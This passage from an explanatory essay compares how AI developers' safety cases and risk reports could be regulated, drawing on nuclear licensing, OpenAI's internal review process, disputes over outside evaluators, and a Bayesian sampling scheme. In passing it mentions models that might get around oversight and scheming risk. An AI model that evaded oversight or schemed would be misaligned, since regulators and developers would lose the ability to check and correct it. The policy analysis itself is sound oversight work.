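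That may change. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. News From The States (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by outside evaluators, though lawmakers are still learning the pitfalls.

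New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state regulation. Some developers already write one document for several regulators. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, is meant to satisfy both California and the EU. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around oversight.

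Congress had not passed any of its three main proposals for regulating AI by 4 December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to nuclear licensing because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

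British officials have had to depend on AI developers' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but a regulator that needs to read a safety argument can't rely on a company's voluntary decisions.

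### OpenAI's guidelines and its outside evaluators

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

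The guidelines nevertheless include several checks that a regulator might want. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the process:

1. The training team writes the documentation, covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
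3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report is similar to the counter-cases that outside reviewers wrote about Gemini. Having a colleague write it before the decision is cheaper and quicker, but a colleague is less independent than an outside reviewer. The pause plan works only if the company keeps its full argument, because someone has to look up which safety cases rely on the premise in doubt.

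All of these checks are internal to OpenAI, which was still implementing them when it published them. They also depend on staff who feel free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They argue that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that unclear rules weaken accountability to outsiders. This is one side of a dispute, but a dissent report would be worth little if its author feared the consequences of writing it.

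OpenAI has separately invited outside evaluators in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said they would have "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that one evaluator, Apollo Research, was to send six staff to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had narrowed their assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

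If Meinke is right, the main problem may be that the company chooses what the evaluator reviews, rather than that the review is narrow. A deep thin slice is also narrow, and four months on one part of one model's training could reveal a great deal. But an ONR inspector chooses which part to examine, and can examine another if the first goes badly. An evaluator who has to accept the company's choice cannot treat a good result as evidence about the parts the company did not offer.

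### Safety cases or risk reports?

Researchers also disagree about what developers should have to disclose. Buhl and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to assess compliance with future rules. They argue that safety cases are more flexible than fixed rules, but accept that fixed rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to follow.

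Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the research group Redwood Research, takes the other side in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report sets out the evidence about how dangerous a company's systems are, without having to conclude that they are safe enough. Greenblatt gives three reasons for preferring it:

- Companies probably won't be able to make strong safety cases for the most dangerous systems, so asking for them would be unproductive.
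- Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe may start to reason towards that conclusion.
- People disagree so much about the size of the risks that shared evidence is more useful than a company's verdict.

The third reason fits the earlier calculation about scheming, in which assessors with different priors reached opposite decisions from the same evidence.

Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, now also prefers risk reports for the near term. Safety cases take more work, and requiring them would restrict AI development much more. The term "safety case" is also a political disadvantage in the United States, because people associate it with nuclear documents that run to hundreds of pages and take a long time to review.

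A risk report can still be misleading. The public version of Anthropic's, for example, misled readers about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Greenblatt's second objection applies more strongly to safety cases, but ONR tries to counter it by requiring them to be balanced and to identify areas of optimism, uncertainty and weakness.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side expects the reader to do. ONR can refuse permission, so it needs an argument that ends in a conclusion it can accept or reject. If a company will release its model whatever the document concludes, readers mainly need to know how much danger they are in, and a risk report provides that more directly. California's current law mostly leaves readers in this second position. The EU falls in between, because its AI Office can demand corrections but does not license each model before release. A law like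 the MONITOR Act would strengthen the case for requiring a full safety argument.

Neither kind of document settles how much of the detail to publish. Attackers who read a complete network for the cyber case would learn that the safeguards have a 20% chance of failing, and probably why. Publishing it might also reveal commercially valuable methods. Regulators have ways to handle such material. When a nuclear document is too sensitive for ONR's computer systems, the operator can keep it, as long as ONR records how to get a copy. Buhl and colleagues say that AI regulation would need, among other institutions, a body that can receive safety cases securely.

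Staffing and speed are harder problems. ONR can bring in technical contractors, but only its own inspectors may make the decision, so a regulator with a small staff cannot rely on hired expertise alone. The outside review of Gemini's safety case took three months, and DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for only four months. A regulator working at that speed would finish its review shortly before the case expired. Dallas allows operators' deadlines to affect which cases an inspector takes first, but never how widely or deeply the inspector reads. An AI regulator that followed this rule would have to delay some releases or read fewer cases.

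AI tools may help regulators review safety cases faster, but they also make safety cases faster to write. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now expects operators to disclose where and how they have used AI in preparing a safety case, including to draft its text or compile its arguments.

### A layered arrangement

One way to reconcile these demands is to give different readers different amounts. The developer would publish a reduced argument and give the regulator the full network. The regulator would examine samples of its own choosing, and would carry out a full review if the stakes were high or a sample failed. Most of these parts have some precedent, though nobody appears to have combined them for AI:

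| Part | Precedent | Position for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced argument for everyone | British military aviation separates the safety case from a report that summarises it | Developers publish summaries and redacted reports, but not arguments pruned by calculation |
| Full network for the regulator | ONR can follow references down to the evidence | The EU can demand documents, but no law in force requires a Bayesian network |
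| Samples chosen by the regulator | ONR's normal practice | Outside evaluators have mostly had to agree their scope with the company |
| More review when stakes are high | The graded approach in nuclear regulation | Laws use size to decide which developers and models they cover, but not how deeply officials should read |
| More review after a failed sample | ONR takes further samples and can withhold permission | The EU can move from documents to its own evaluations |

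The regulator must sample from the full network, because if the developer has removed H from the reduced argument, sampling only that argument will never pick H. To notice premises missing even from the full network, the regulator would have to form its own expectations first, as ONR's inspectors do.

Requiring a full Bayesian network could also backfire. ONR stresses that a safety case is for the operator's own use, with regulators as secondary readers. BlackBerry QNX built its networks to convince its own safety engineers, who had good reason to look for mistakes. A developer that built one only because a regulator demanded it might fill in several hundred probabilities without much thought. The regulator could guard against this by asking the developer's staff to explain a few of the numbers and how they used them.

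High stakes are harder to identify in AI than in nuclear power. An inspector can judge a plant's hazard partly from the amount of radioactive material on the site, whatever the operator's safety case concludes. An AI model's hazard depends on its capabilities, which the developer disputes when it makes an inability argument. If the regulator read a case closely only when the developer's own tests showed a dangerous capability, it would miss a model that passed because of poor elicitation. The criteria for close reading should therefore include facts that do not depend on those tests, such as the computing power used to train the model, how widely people will use it and whether the developer's earlier cases had serious faults.

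If a sample fails, the regulator does not have to go straight to a full review or a refusal. Suppose it approves the cyber release if confidence is at least 0.93. It could first check whether elicitation was adequate (H). If it was, the regulator would approve even if the safeguards (B) did not work, so it would need to investigate them only if elicitation was inadequate.

This procedure always leads to the same decision as investigating both premises from the start. But the regulator needs the second investigation only 18% of the time, so it averages 1.18 investigations instead of two. ONR's practice of widening the sample after a failure makes sense for the same reason.

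Inspectors will more often find flaws that make them less confident in the elicitation, such as an outdated tool or too few attempts for the model, and will seldom find that a premise is false. In the cyber network, confidence in the top-level claim drops below 0.93 once the prior for H falls from 0.9 to less than about 0.75. An inspector could therefore justify a wider review without proving that the elicitation failed. But the regulator can calculate the 0.75 threshold only if it has the developer's probability tables as well as the list of premises.
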